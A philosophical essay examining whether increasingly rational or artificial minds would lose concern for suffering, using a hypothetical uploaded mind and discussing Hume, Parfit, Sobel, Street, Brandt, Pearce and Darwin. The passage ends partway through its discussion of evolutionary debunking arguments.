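# Would Growing Rationality Erode Concern for Suffering?

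## The question and the terms it needs

Most people want suffering to stop, first their own and usually other people's too. Some writers trace such desires to evolution, which makes it easy to think that this one could disappear. Minds that reason better than humans do, or that run on different hardware, might have no use for it. The debate over this possibility draws on moral philosophy, psychology and the philosophy of mind, and it contains two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether concern for suffering would fade, and the other is whether suffering would matter any less if that concern faded.

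A hypothetical case helps to keep them apart. Anna lives at a time when engineers can copy a human mind onto a computer, and she has moved onto one. She can switch off pain and edit her emotions, turning grief down or removing jealousy. One day she watches footage from a hospital burns ward, where a nurse is changing the dressings of a man who still has an ordinary human body. Anna knows exactly what is happening to him, and she has no wish to hurt anyone. But nothing like this can happen to her any more, and she could delete whatever in her makes the footage hard to watch. So she asks why she should still care that he, or anyone else, suffers.

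### Three senses of "rational"

Suppose that Anna is also more rational than any human has ever been. What follows from that depends on the sense of the word.

*Instrumental rationality* is choosing effective means to whatever ends one has. It places no limit on the ends themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) treats it as an important part of practical rationality and reports that some philosophers take it to be the whole. The encyclopedia's *Structural Rationality* (2023) adapts an example from the philosopher Stephen Darwall in which Jo is set on killing Jay as violently as she can and thinks that a cleaver would be the most violent means, yet does not intend to use one. Jo is irrational, but Darwall argues that it does not follow that she has a strong reason to pick up the cleaver. Her fault is only that her intentions and beliefs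 do not fit together, and she could fix that just as well by giving up the murder. Similarly, a perfectly instrumentally rational Anna might run the best burns charity in the world or never think of the ward again, depending on what she wants.

*Epistemic rationality* is forming beliefs that fit the evidence. A believer in astrology falls short of it. If Anna is fully rational in this sense, she has accurate beliefs about how bad the man's pain is, how long it will last, and which drug would ease it. She may or may not care that he is in pain.

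*Substantive rationality* is responding to reasons that favour some ends over others, if there are such reasons. Philosophers often use the term more broadly, for responding to reasons of every kind, including evidence, but Anna's case concerns reasons for ends. Someone who stakes her life savings on a horse race may have perfectly coherent plans and still be ignoring strong reasons against them. If the man's pain is in itself a reason to want it to stop, then Anna is missing something when she shrugs, even if her logic is good. Some philosophers, including John Broome, reserve the word "rationality" for coherence among a person's attitudes, though they do not deny that people have reasons. If they are right about the word, one can ask instead whether Anna has a reason to care.

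### Suffering, empathy and concern

*Suffering* is experience that feels bad to the one who has it, whether bodily or emotional. Pain is only part of it, since Anna could still be lonely or afraid with her pain switched off.

On this definition, suffering requires *phenomenal consciousness*, which means that there is something it is like, from the inside, to be in a state. A thermostat registers heat, but presumably there is nothing it is like to be a thermostat. The burned man's nerves register damage too, but he also feels pain. *Sentience* is the capacity for conscious experience, and *valence* is the pleasant or unpleasant quality of an experience. It is an open question whether a mind on a computer would be phenomenally conscious, and therefore whether the uploaded Anna has any suffering left to switch off. Losing consciousness would differ from keeping it and deciding that it is unimportant.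 A mind might decide that if it came to agree with the illusionists, philosophers who hold that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist or is not as it seems.

*Affective empathy* is feeling something like what another is feeling. *Concern for suffering* is a standing motive to prevent or relieve suffering for its own sake, in oneself or in others. Everyday English blurs the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Edward Titchener introduced "empathy" into English in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*; before then, the usual word was "sympathy". In *These Things Called Empathy*, the psychologist Daniel Batson lists eight phenomena now called empathy. They include coming to feel as another person feels, feeling distress at the sight of someone's suffering, and feeling *for* the sufferer, which he calls empathic concern. *The Nature of Empathy*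 similarly distinguishes an empathizer's personal distress from concern for the other when discussing how empathy develops. Batson's empathic concern is close to concern for suffering, but it is an emotion, and a motive can outlast an emotion. For example, a tired nurse may feel very little at the end of a shift but still want her patients' pain to stop.

The words "for its own sake" also exclude much helpful behaviour. In *Rationality and Reasons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a power-hungry businessman who basks in the sun only because his doctor has warned that he must relax or lose the health he needs to pursue his ambitions. He wants enjoyment only as a means. Similarly, if Anna funded the burns ward only to win votes, she would have no concern for suffering in this sense, even if she paid for a lot of pain relief.

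Her controls let her change one of these things without the others. If she switches off only her own pain, she suffers less and may go on helping the ward exactly as before. If she instead removes her affective empathy, the footage no longer makes her wince, but she still wants the man's pain to end and makes sure he gets a better drug. If she keeps the empathy and deletes the concern, the footage is as unpleasant as ever, so she turns it off, which ends her distress but does nothing for his. She could become a better reasoner, in the instrumental and epistemic senses, in any of these versions. The example shows only that these things are distinct. In human beings they may well change together, and whether they do is a question for psychologists.

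### The argument in six steps

Several writers supply parts of an argument that minds like Anna's will stop caring, and that suffering will then no longer give them a reason to act. The reconstruction below combines their claims, and some of these writers do not accept its conclusion.

1. Concern for suffering is an evolved desire.
2. Rationality does not require it.
3. Its supports weaken when minds gain control over their emotions, change *substrate* (the physical material a mind runs on, such as neurons or silicon) or dismiss consciousness as unimportant.
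4. So concern for suffering will tend to fade among more rational minds.
5. *Welfare-based values*, which judge outcomes wholly or largely by how well or badly lives go for those who live them, have force only for minds that share them.
6. So welfare-based values lose their force.

The general idea behind (1) appears in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter*. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of a gene, but humans do not set out to leave copies of their genes. According to Yudkowsky, animals were learning from rewards, such as the taste of fat or sugar, long before any brain could represent a goal as abstract as reproductive fitness. Those rewards had gone along with reproduction in the past. Humans inherited them as desires and still pursue them, with contraception and chocolate, whether or not they lead to offspring. Yudkowsky mentions love for one's children but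 does not discuss concern for suffering, so (1) extends his account. The National Association of Scholars' *Transhumanism and the Cure for Suffering* gives an evolutionary explanation of pain, describing it as a steering device that pushes animals away from what harms their reproductive prospects. This explains why creatures suffer, but not why one creature should mind another's suffering. Yudkowsky responds "So what?" to the evolutionary origin of human tastes and sees no ground for giving them up.

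Premise (2) is easy to accept if rationality is only instrumental and epistemic, since Anna can excel at both kinds and care only about chess. If there is also substantive rationality, (2) is what the two sides dispute. If (2) is false, (4) may be backwards, because minds that respond better to reasons would care more. Even if (2) is true, very little follows from it alone. Rationality does not require anyone to enjoy music either, and that is no reason to expect good reasoners to stop listening to it.

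So the argument depends mostly on (3). In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Kaj Sotala argues that human values have stayed roughly the same because of various limits, such as people's inability to rewrite their desires, merge their minds or copy themselves. Technology may remove those limits. He draws on a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with the materials it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and repeated the process. The strands that copied themselves fastest came to dominate. After 74 generations, a sequence of 4,500 bases had shrunk to 220, because the rest was no longer needed and slowed copying. Sotala expects minds that shed unneeded human traits to outcompete those that keep them.

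This worry is serious, but it concerns selection rather than rationality. Spiegelman's RNA became shorter through selection, without any reasoning, and a population of minds could lose its concern for suffering in the same way without any of them becoming more rational. To reach (4), the argument needs a link between being more rational and having the powers that (3) describes, and a second link between having those powers and using them against one's own concern. Better reasoners might well build the technology sooner, which supports the first link, but the second is weaker. If Anna now cares about the man in the ward and reasons well, she will see that deleting her concern would make her less likely to help him. Because she cares about him, that gives her a reason to keep it.

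### When concern fades and reasons do not

Step (4) is a prediction that observers could in principle check by watching what happens to minds as they become more rational. Premise (5) is a claim about value, so observing what minds want could not confirm it.

Suppose an even more extreme version of (4) comes true. Every mind except that of the man in the ward is like Anna's after she has deleted her concern. His pain is as bad as it would have been if everyone sympathised with him. Does anyone have a reason to relieve it?

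*Realism about value* is the view that some things are good or bad regardless of anyone's attitudes to them. *Subjectivism about reasons* is the view that an agent's reasons all come from what the agent wants, or would want after ideal deliberation. The first is a view about value and the second a view about reasons, but they tend to support opposite answers here. A realist can hold that the man's agony is bad and that its badness gives Anna a reason to help, whether or not she cares. For a subjectivist, if Anna's indifference would survive full information and careful thought, she has no reason to help him unless doing so serves something else she wants. Parfit rejects subjectivism, and the philosopher Sharon Street defends a version of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* also describes expressivists, who take judgements about reasons to express plans and attitudes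 rather than state facts, and Kantian constructivists, who think that agents commit themselves to certain principles in willing anything at all. A Kantian constructivist could deny realism and still hold that Anna has a reason to help, provided that concern for others is among those principles.

If realism is true and the man's agony is bad in itself, then (5) is false, and (4) can be true while (6) is false. Everybody could stop caring, and the reasons to help would remain even though nobody acted on them. *Structural Rationality* recounts Broome's example of Lois, who doesn't know that the fish in front of her contains salmonella. She has a decisive reason not to eat it but no inclination to hold back, which shows that a person can have a reason without a motive. The example does not refute subjectivism, because Lois presumably wants to stay well, and a subjectivist can trace her reason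 to that desire. Anna, by contrast, knows the facts and lacks the desire.

Even a subjectivist can resist (6), which is ambiguous. Welfare-based values might lose their force for the minds that have changed, or they might lose it for everyone. Premise (5) supports only the first reading. People who still care keep their reasons, and what they care about can include suffering that will happen long after everyone else has lost interest. The essayist Brian Tomasik, in *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails*, takes a position of this sort. He is replying to a wager. Let *P* be the probability that moral realism is true; then the expected value of an action is

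*P* × (its value if realism is true) + (1 − *P*) × 0,

where the zero stands for the assumption that nothing matters if realism is false. Only the first term can make a difference, so one should act as though realism were true. Tomasik rejects the zero. Things can still matter *to us*, he argues, with no moral truth behind them. If someone published the moral truth in a book he would read it with interest and would not feel obliged to obey it. His own values are the kind that (5) describes, and he goes on holding them.

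### What welfare is

Premises (5) and (6) concern welfare, or well-being, meaning what is good *for* someone apart from anything it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* calls the strict view that only welfare has value "welfarism", and sorts accounts of welfare into three families.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. Jeremy Bentham thought the value of a pleasure depends mainly on how long it lasts and how intense it is. This has the awkward implication that a barely sentient oyster with faint pleasures would have a better life than a fulfilled human being if the oyster lived long enough. Robert Nozick's experience machine raises a different difficulty. The machine would give its user any experience she liked, such as writing a great novel, without her actually doing it. Nozick thought it would be a big mistake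 to plug in.

Desire theorists say that a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants. They can explain the trouble with the machine, because most people want to write the novel, not just to feel as if they had. They have difficulty with strange or manufactured desires. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a powerful craving every morning, and the user can always satisfy the craving for free. Taking the drug would add a satisfied desire to every day, but it is hard to see what good that would do. Some desire theorists therefore count only the desires a fully informed person would have. John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who wants above all to count blades of grass suggests that information may not be enough.

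Objective list theorists hold that certain things, perhaps knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Critics call this elitist. One answer is a hybrid theory, on which such goods benefit a person only when she enjoys or wants them.

All three theories imply that the pain of the man in the ward is bad for him, because it hurts, he wants it to stop, and almost any list of what makes a life go well or badly would count agony against it. The theories differ over Anna. If she edits herself into permanent contentment, a hedonist has to count that as a gain. A desire theorist needs to know whether to count her earlier desires or the ones she installed, and a list theorist would consider what happened to her friendships. A hedonist would say that a copy of Anna with goals but no consciousness had no welfare, though some desire theorists might say it had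 some.

None of these theories makes the man's welfare depend on whether Anna cares about him. This is easiest to forget with the desire theory, because subjectivists about reasons also appeal to desires. They mean the desires of the person deciding what to do, whereas on the desire theory the man's welfare depends on his own desires, including his desire for the pain to stop.

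## Whether reason alone can require concern for suffering

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, gave a classic defence of premise (2), that rationality does not require concern for suffering. He thought reason could show people how to get what they want but could never find fault with what they ultimately want. If he was right, Anna makes no mistake of reasoning when she watches the burned man without wanting to help him. Parfit tried to show that Hume was wrong, starting with people's own future pain.

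### Hume on what reason can judge

Hume argues in *Of the influencing motives of the will* that people use reason in two ways, to work out abstract relations, as in arithmetic, and to discover what causes what. Neither, he argues, moves anyone to act without a desire. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debt, and if he did not care about paying it, the total would not affect what he did.

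Hume also argues that desires and emotions, which he calls passions, cannot conflict with reason. A belief can be false because it represents the world, but a passion such as anger represents nothing, just as being thirsty or more than five feet tall represents nothing. People call a passion unreasonable when it depends on a belief in something that does not exist, or when it leads them to choose means that will not work, but Hume thinks the error is then in the judgement, not the passion. He concludes that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger, or to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness.

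So Hume supports (2), but he offers little help in getting from (2) to (4), the prediction that concern will fade among more rational minds. He thinks reason changes a desire by correcting a belief. For example, someone who longs for a fruit stops longing for it on learning that it tastes bad. If Anna's concern depends on the belief that the man is in pain, and he is, better reasoning will not remove it unless the illusionists can show that something is wrong with the belief. Hume also counts benevolence among the calm passions, instincts that people feel so faintly that they mistake them for reason, so a very composed mind could have plenty of it.

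Hume's argument has a gap, however. Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, points out that Hume seems to treat every judgement about rationality as a judgement about what is likely to be true. Parfit had protested that there are reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing. Hume could answer that an action is irrational only if the agent's beliefs about its effects are irrational, but Hubin offers the counterexample of a gambler who wants only to win as much as he can. The gambler knows that the events he is betting on are independent of one another, yet he bets as if they were not. His bet is irrational even though his beliefs are not, so something can be contrary to reason without representing anything.

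Hubin still thinks Hume's conclusion is broadly right. In the updated version he defends, one can criticise an ultimate desire for getting in the way of a person's other desires, but never for its content alone. This means rationality could work against concern in one way. If caring about the man in the ward kept Anna from nearly everything else she wanted, she might have an instrumental reason to stop caring. She would have to weigh that reason against her wish to see him helped, and the result would depend on how much she cared to begin with.

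### The agony argument

Many subjectivists accept that some people have no reason to be moral. It is much harder to accept that some people have no reason to avoid their own agony, which is why Parfit builds his main argument on this second claim. Parfit uses "reason" to mean a fact that counts in favour of a belief, a desire or an action, such as the fact that calling an ambulance might save someone's life.

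Suppose engineers warn Anna that her pain controls will fail for an hour next month. She will be in agony unless she presses a button today. Parfit's argument applies to her as follows.

(a) Anna knows that she will be in agony unless she presses the button.

(b) Even after ideal deliberation, she has no desire to avoid this agony, and avoiding it would serve nothing else that she wants.

(c) If subjectivism about reasons is true, she therefore has no reason to press the button.

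(d) But she does have a reason to press it.

(e) So subjectivism is false.

Parfit thinks (b) is possible even if an experience would not be agony unless Anna wanted it to stop. He agrees that she will want it to stop when it comes, but says that she may not care now. His evidence, as Edward (2022) recounts in *St. Petersburg covers, the agony argument, and Notes from Underground*, is that many people who believed in Hell tried to stop sinning only when they fell ill and Hell seemed near. Those people may have failed to imagine Hell vividly enough, and a subjectivist can require ideal deliberators to imagine it properly. But Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, concedes on the subjectivists' behalf that vivid imagination might not make someone care in advance in every possible case. He adds that even if it did so for all human beings, there could be other kinds of agents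 for whom it did not, and subjectivism is supposed to be a theory of everyone's reasons.

Parfit uses "agony" to mean the state of having a sensation that one intensely dislikes. He thinks this state is bad, but that the raw sensation is not bad in itself and that nobody has a reason to like or dislike it. The badness of agony therefore depends on the sufferer's dislike of what she is feeling at the time, but not on whether she cared about it beforehand or whether anybody else cares.

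### Sobel's reply

Sobel accepts (d) and rejects (c). Parfit grants that Anna will want the agony to end during the hour she suffers it, and that a subjectivist can explain why she has a reason to end it then. Sobel proposes what he calls the Reasons Transfer Principle: if someone will later have a reason to get something, they have a reason now to help bring it about. So Anna has a reason to press the button today, even though she does not yet care about the agony.

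Sobel compares such a principle with the requirement to take the means to one's ends, which subjectivists already apply to everyone. Neither requires people to want anything in particular, so a subjectivist may be able to apply the principle even to people who do not care about their futures. The principle implies that if Anna were going to spend next year wanting to drive a fire truck, she would have a reason to learn to drive one.

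This preserves much of subjectivism, because all of Anna's reasons still originate in what she likes, dislikes or wants at some time, and she needed no reason to have those attitudes. If critics insist that the view is no longer subjectivism, Sobel is happy to drop the label and keep the view. He can also point out that Parfit himself accepts that some reasons come from attitudes nobody has a reason to have, such as the dislike involved in agony.

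But Sobel has to give up the idea that only present desires count. In his account, a person who deliberates ideally must care now about what she will care about later, whatever she was like before. Shemmer (2019), also a subjectivist, argues in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* that Sobel has not justified this requirement. Sobel says that it serves the agent's concerns, but this assumes that her future concerns count today, which is the point in dispute. It is not enough that they will be hers. Anna's birthday ten years from now will be hers too, but that gives her no reason to celebrate it this afternoon. Shemmer also imagines someone who will one day lose his intellectual interests and live for money, and doubts that this person must start working now toward a goal that does not attract him. In Shemmer's own view, future reasons count in the present only sometimes.

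From the other side, Chappell objects in *Parfit's Ethics* that Sobel explains at most why Anna should press the button, not why she should *want* to avoid the agony. Sobel would dispute this, because on his account the fact that she will care later is a reason to care now. Chappell's other objection is harder to answer. For Sobel, Anna's future desire to escape agony gives her a reason only because she will have it, so an equally strong future desire to count blades of grass, or to be in agony without enjoying it in any way, would give her just as strong a reason. Chappell thinks that the desire to avoid agony is warranted and that a gratuitous desire for agony is not, whereas a subjectivist has to say that the first is merely far more common.

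### Future-Tuesday indifference

Parfit uses a second case to test whether a pattern of concern can be irrational in itself. In an interview, Parfit (1995) describes a man who cares equally about his whole future, except that he does not care at all what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. He knows he will regret this, but he does not care about that either. Parfit compares him with ordinary people who put off an ordeal even though the delay will make it worse. Postponing the pain does not make it hurt less or make it any less theirs.

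A subjectivist could criticise the man as incoherent, as the philosopher Michael Smith does, because he minds pain on six days of the week and not on the seventh, with nothing to justify the difference. Parfit answers that a distinction is arbitrary only if it fails to match any real reason. To call the man's preference arbitrary, one must already hold that the day of the week is no reason to mind pain less and that the amount of pain is a reason to mind it more. Chappell adds that the man could become coherent by not minding his agony on any day, which would make things worse. Similarly, a mind without concern for anybody's suffering could be consistent in its indifference, so a demand for coherence would not expose any fault in it.

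*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post by Chappell, describes and criticises a paper in which Sharon Street defends the man. Street distinguishes two versions of the story. In one, he is indifferent only to *future* Tuesdays, so his preferences change at midnight. He schedules the operation on Monday, then tries desperately to cancel it on Tuesday. This is almost a conflict between two people, and it is unclear whether his fault is irrationality or something more like cruelty to the person he becomes on Tuesdays.

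In the other version, he is also indifferent to Tuesday pain when Tuesday comes. Street calls this man Indy and imagines that a bizarre evolutionary history has given him a weekly cycle. Every Tuesday he feels detached from pain, much as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the heat of burning coals. Described in this detail, Indy is strange but not obviously irrational, since his preferences are consistent and he knows what his Tuesdays will be like.

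Chappell thinks Street has made Indy reasonable by removing most of his suffering. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain. So he may simply be choosing to have pain when it won't make him suffer, as anyone might. Chappell proposes a third version, in which Indy's psychology is the same all week and his indifference depends on the idea of Tuesday itself. Indy chooses whether a machine will give him moderate suffering on Wednesday, or intense suffering on Tuesday while making him believe it is Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses Tuesday, Chappell says, he no longer looks reasonable.

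The third version is the fairest test of Parfit's claim because only the day varies. It is inconclusive, since Chappell relies on the intuition that choosing Tuesday is irrational, and a determined Humean can say that the choice is only very odd. But it does show why Anna cannot use Indy's defence. Indy's detachment makes his own Tuesdays less bad, but hers does not reduce the suffering of the man in the ward.

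### From one's own agony to other people's

Even if Anna has a reason to press the button, it is only a reason to spare herself. Chappell sets out an argument from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* for extending concern to other people. The argument opposes rational egoism, the view that each person has most reason to do whatever would make their own life go best. Egoists say it is irrational to prefer a small benefit now to a much larger one later merely because it comes sooner. But they see nothing irrational in preferring a small benefit for oneself to a much larger one for someone else merely because it is one's own.

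Parfit thinks this position is unstable because "I" and "now" are alike in the relevant respect. Anna is always a particular person deciding at a particular time. She can ask why she should make a sacrifice for the man in the ward, but she can also ask why she should make one today for the Anna of next month. The egoist can reasonably answer that next month's pain will feel just as bad as today's, but the same answer applies to the man's pain, which hurts him as much as it would hurt her.

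The argument does not show that anyone must care about others. Instead of extending her concern to other people, Anna could narrow it to what she wants at the moment, which is roughly what a Humean would let her do. To show that she has a reason to care about the man in the ward, Parfit also needs the objective claim that future agony gives her a reason because of what it will be like for the person who has it. If that is why she should press the button, it is hard to see why she would have no such reason when the agony is someone else's. Sobel, by contrast, explains why she should press it by appealing only to her own later wishes.

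Sobel considers a version of the challenge from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who asked why reasons should extend from the present moment to a person's whole life but not to other people. Sobel replies that the answer depends on what an agent is. Human beings last through time, so Anna's later concerns are hers in a way that the man's never are. Creatures that lasted only a moment would get their reasons from that moment alone. This is a reasonable place to draw the line if personal identity is as important as it seems. Anyone who accepts Parfit's argument that identity is not what matters in survival would have less reason to draw it there.

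If Sobel's principle did extend to other people, one person's reasons would give everyone else reasons too. Anna would then have a reason to relieve the man's pain, because he has a reason to want relief. But she would also have some reason to help a torturer who wanted a victim, because the principle would give her reasons to satisfy whatever desires people happen to have. She would have reason to relieve suffering only because people usually want it to stop.

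### Brandt's test

Richard Brandt proposed a way of criticising desires that does not require a list of things worth wanting. As Hubin explains it, a person repeatedly pictures the available relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Brandt called this process cognitive psychotherapy. A desire is irrational if it would die out under this treatment, and rational if the treatment would leave it in place or produce it. Someone who wanted children, for example, would have to picture the dirty diapers, the sleepless nights and the squabbles, and presumably the good parts too.

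Brandt expected benevolence to survive in a fully rational person. The philosopher Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, traces this to a claim about small children. In their second year, they respond to other people with affective empathy and with sympathy, by which Brandt meant disliking others' unpleasant states and liking their pleasant ones. Because these responses appear so early, he thought they were innate rather than learned and expected them to resist extinction. He thought a fully rational person would extend them to future generations as much as to the present one.

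Piper calls the inference from early appearance to innateness controversial. She also notes that Brandt moves from emotions to a desire. He defines benevolence as a desire for others' happiness. This desire and the emotions of empathy and sympathy can each occur without the other, as can Anna's wish to help and her wince.

Piper's main objection is that the result depends on contingent psychology. On Brandt's account, benevolence is irrational for anyone who would lose it after repeated exposure to the facts, and that could be everyone. Yet Brandt wants to say in advance that benevolence is rational. Piper argues that if rationality depends on which desires exposure will extinguish, he should wait to find out.

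Brandt's evidence from infants would not apply to an artificial mind, which might have no second year of life, and this is a serious weakness when the question is about unfamiliar minds. His test also links two otherwise separate questions, whether concern would fade and whether people ought to have it. If careful attention to burns wards made everyone stop caring, Brandt would have to conclude that their concern had been irrational. He would not have to conclude this if they had deleted their concern, because only a loss that came from attending to the facts would count.

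Hubin doubts that even such a loss would show much. He imagines someone who wants tripe for dinner but would lose the desire if he repeatedly pictured where tripe comes from. He still has a reason to order the tripe, because the exercise reveals only that he is squeamish. Similarly, if Anna found the footage so unpleasant that she stopped wanting to help the man, her reaction would reflect her own squeamishness, not whether he was worth helping. Hubin also argues that if vivid exposure would give someone a new desire, it does not follow that she has a reason to act on it now, while she lacks it. On his view, an Anna who has deleted her concern can therefore admit that watching more footage would restore it and still have no reason to help.

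### Pearce and the view from everywhere

David Pearce, who hopes biotechnology will phase out involuntary suffering, thinks accurate knowledge is enough to require impartial concern. In *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), a collection of forum posts, he compares two agents, Jane and Jill. Jane wants a hamburger and acts on that. Jill also considers the cow, whose preference not to have its throat slit is much stronger than anyone's preference for a burger. Pearce says Jane is irrational, although her choice is rational on most accounts of rational choice. In his view, an ideally rational agent takes a "God's eye point-of-view" and gives impartial weight to every first-person perspective that her actions can affect.

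Pearce first argues that Jane is under an illusion. Each person seems to herself to be the centre of the world, because natural selection favoured animals that saw things that way. Jane only has better access to her own preferences than to the cow's, which does not make hers more important. Jill has no direct access to the preferences of her elderly future self, yet she would be foolish to empty her pension fund for that reason. Pearce insists that Jill does not need to be a moral realist to respect other people's preferences, just as she does not need to be one to respect those of her future self.

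The argument works against anyone who believes that her own pain is special in the universe. But Jane can agree that the cow's preference is stronger than hers and just as real, and that nothing privileges her point of view, and still eat the burger because she wants it. She would have no false belief for Pearce to correct. He acknowledges that "rational" can be defined to leave out other subjects' preferences, and asks why anyone should favour that definition. That is a fair question, but anyone who answers it in his favour is making a claim about which preferences an agent ought to serve, which goes beyond accuracy.

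Pearce's second argument is about what it takes to understand pain. He says that a person who enjoys watching a frightened animal squirm misunderstands what the animal is going through, since panic is not enjoyable to the one feeling it. He compares this with stimulating someone's brain until everything seems funny, even her own child drowning. Agony is inherently disturbing, so Pearce doubts that it makes sense to speak of understanding extreme distress from the inside while remaining indifferent to it.

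One can resist this by distinguishing knowing about a pain from having it. On Parfit's account of agony, the man in the ward intensely dislikes his sensations. Anna can know exactly how intensely he dislikes them without disliking anything herself. Pearce would say that she doesn't fully know what the pain is like, and perhaps she doesn't. But then it would be the experience of sharing his pain that moved her, and it remains open whether a mind could represent every fact about that pain without feeling it. A mind might also reproduce the pain in one part of itself and keep it from affecting what the other parts do.

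Suppose, though, that full understanding does require feeling the pain, and that Anna feels it. She will now want her own experience of pain to stop, and she could achieve that by breaking the connection. Pearce asks why people with mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone else touched, don't wantonly harm each other. Their restraint could be self-protection. Anna is concerned for the man's suffering only if she also wants his pain to end when she no longer feels it, and even a perfectly accurate understanding of his pain doesn't guarantee that she will.

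Pearce has a stronger case for the more modest claim that much actual callousness involves mistakes, for example about how badly an injury hurts or whether an animal is frightened. A mind that corrected those mistakes would often care more, provided it already had some concern. Even Hume could accept this, because changing a belief can redirect an existing desire. Pearce also allows that a "narrow" superintelligence, very capable in some respects, might turn people into paperclips with no insight into what it was doing to them. So he does not think that capability alone brings concern.

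### Which kind of rationality each side needs

If "rational" covers only instrumental and epistemic rationality, and perhaps a requirement that a person's desires fit together, the objections from Parfit, Brandt and Pearce do not refute (2). But (4) must then use the word in the same sense, and being rational in that sense does not by itself remove anyone's ultimate desires.

Rejecting (2) requires substantive rationality. Parfit and Chappell say so openly, and hold that what agony is like gives everyone a reason to want to avoid it. Pearce hopes to reject (2) with epistemic rationality alone, but he also needs a claim about whose preferences an agent ought to serve. Sobel's principle falls between these positions, because it requires people to care about their own futures without requiring them to care about anyone else's.

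Even if Parfit is right, a cleverer mind would not necessarily care more about suffering. Anna could become much better at physics and planning without becoming any better at responding to the reason that the man's pain gives her.

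## Whether an evolutionary origin discredits concern for suffering

Parfit thinks it obvious that agony gives everyone a reason to avoid it. An opponent can agree that this seems obvious and ask why it does. If people think suffering is bad only because ancestors who minded it left more children, their conviction may be no better founded than a taste for sugar. This is a *debunking argument*, an argument that a belief is unjustified because its cause did not track the truth. An opponent could use it to argue from premise (1), that concern for suffering is an evolved desire, that such concern is optional.

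Even a successful debunking argument does not show that a belief is false. In *Evolution and Impartiality*, Kahane (2014) imagines cult members who discover that they all believe their leader is great because somebody brainwashed them. He might still be great, but they no longer have any reason to think so. Similarly, an evolutionary debunking argument could show at most that nobody is justified in believing that the pain of the man in the burns ward is bad.

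### Darwin's hive bees

Darwin, in *Descent of Man*, thought it highly probable that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed about as far as a human's. Hunger is strong but brief, and an animal that has eaten hardly remembers it, whereas its attachment to its companions lasts. An animal that could recall its past would be unhappy to remember when a brief urge had overcome that attachment. Language would then let the group express its wishes, and habit would strengthen each member's obedience to them.

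Darwin did not expect every animal that developed a conscience to arrive at human morals. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. They would still have a conscience, but it would trouble them about different things.

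The example alarmed the Victorian writer Frances Cobbe. In *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man*, Lillehammer recounts her reply that Darwin had reduced conscience to a provincial prejudice that better-informed people on Mars would smile at. The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick was calmer, and felt sure that a superior bee would want a milder way to control the population. Darwin doubted this, since many human societies had practised infanticide. He told Cobbe that the bees had acquired their instincts for the good of their community. Lillehammer points out that if this justifies the bees' behaviour, Darwin also seems committed to approving of infanticide wherever it serves a human community.

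Lillehammer calls Cobbe's objection the contingency challenge: if humans had evolved differently, they would have held different ethical beliefs even if the ethical facts had stayed the same. Sidgwick's answer was that if every moral principle people have ever held has natural causes, then having such causes cannot distinguish the true principles from the false ones. He also saw no reason to single out moral beliefs for distrust.

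The bees are a weaker example for suffering than for duties in general. They differ from humans over whom to kill, but nothing in the story suggests that injuries hurt them less or that they don't mind being hurt. The difference is in whose suffering counts. Darwin's observations of real animals fit this. He reports that other pelicans must have fed an old, blind and very fat pelican on a salt lake in Utah, and that a small monkey at the Zoological Gardens attacked a baboon it dreaded in order to save its keeper. But he also reports that herds expel wounded animals or gore them to death, and he thought that social feelings extend only to members of the same group. So evolution explains concern for some individuals and not others fairly well, but it is less clear that it explains concern for a stranger whom Anna sees only on a screen.

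### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) develops the worry into an argument against realism. A creature that took danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would soon have died out. People across cultures think that survival is worth pursuing, that their own children come first, and that they should return favours. Street argues that selection shaped these judgements indirectly. It acted on older, wordless tendencies, such as the pull a bird feels towards feeding its young, and these tendencies influence what people conclude on reflection. If humans had evolved like lions, men might often have felt that the situation demanded killing another man's children. She admits the details are speculative but thinks the outline is sound enough to ask what would follow.

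Street asks realists how natural selection is related to the truths about value in which they believe.

Realists may say that natural selection has no relation to the truth about value. Selection would then act on our values as wind and tides act on a boat bound for Bermuda, which could drift there only by luck, and most of our beliefs about value would probably be wrong. A realist may object that people reason about their values and revise them. Street answers that such reasoning always tests some value judgements against others, so if evolution has distorted all of them, it has also distorted the ones we use to correct the rest.

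Or they may say that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp the truth about value. Parfit once suggested that humans may have been selected for responding to reasons, as cheetahs were for speed. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a rival, in which the judgement that one should return a favour works like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface. The judgement links a situation to a response that helped ancestors reproduce, and it would have done so whether or not it was true. Street thinks the rival hypothesis is simpler and clearer, and better explains why people make these judgements and not others.

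She also considers whether the ability to recognise truths about value might be a by-product of some other ability, as the ability to do astrophysics presumably is. She argues that such a specialised capacity is no more likely to have arisen by accident than the human eye, and that if it did not arise by accident, the realist still has to explain how selection produced it.

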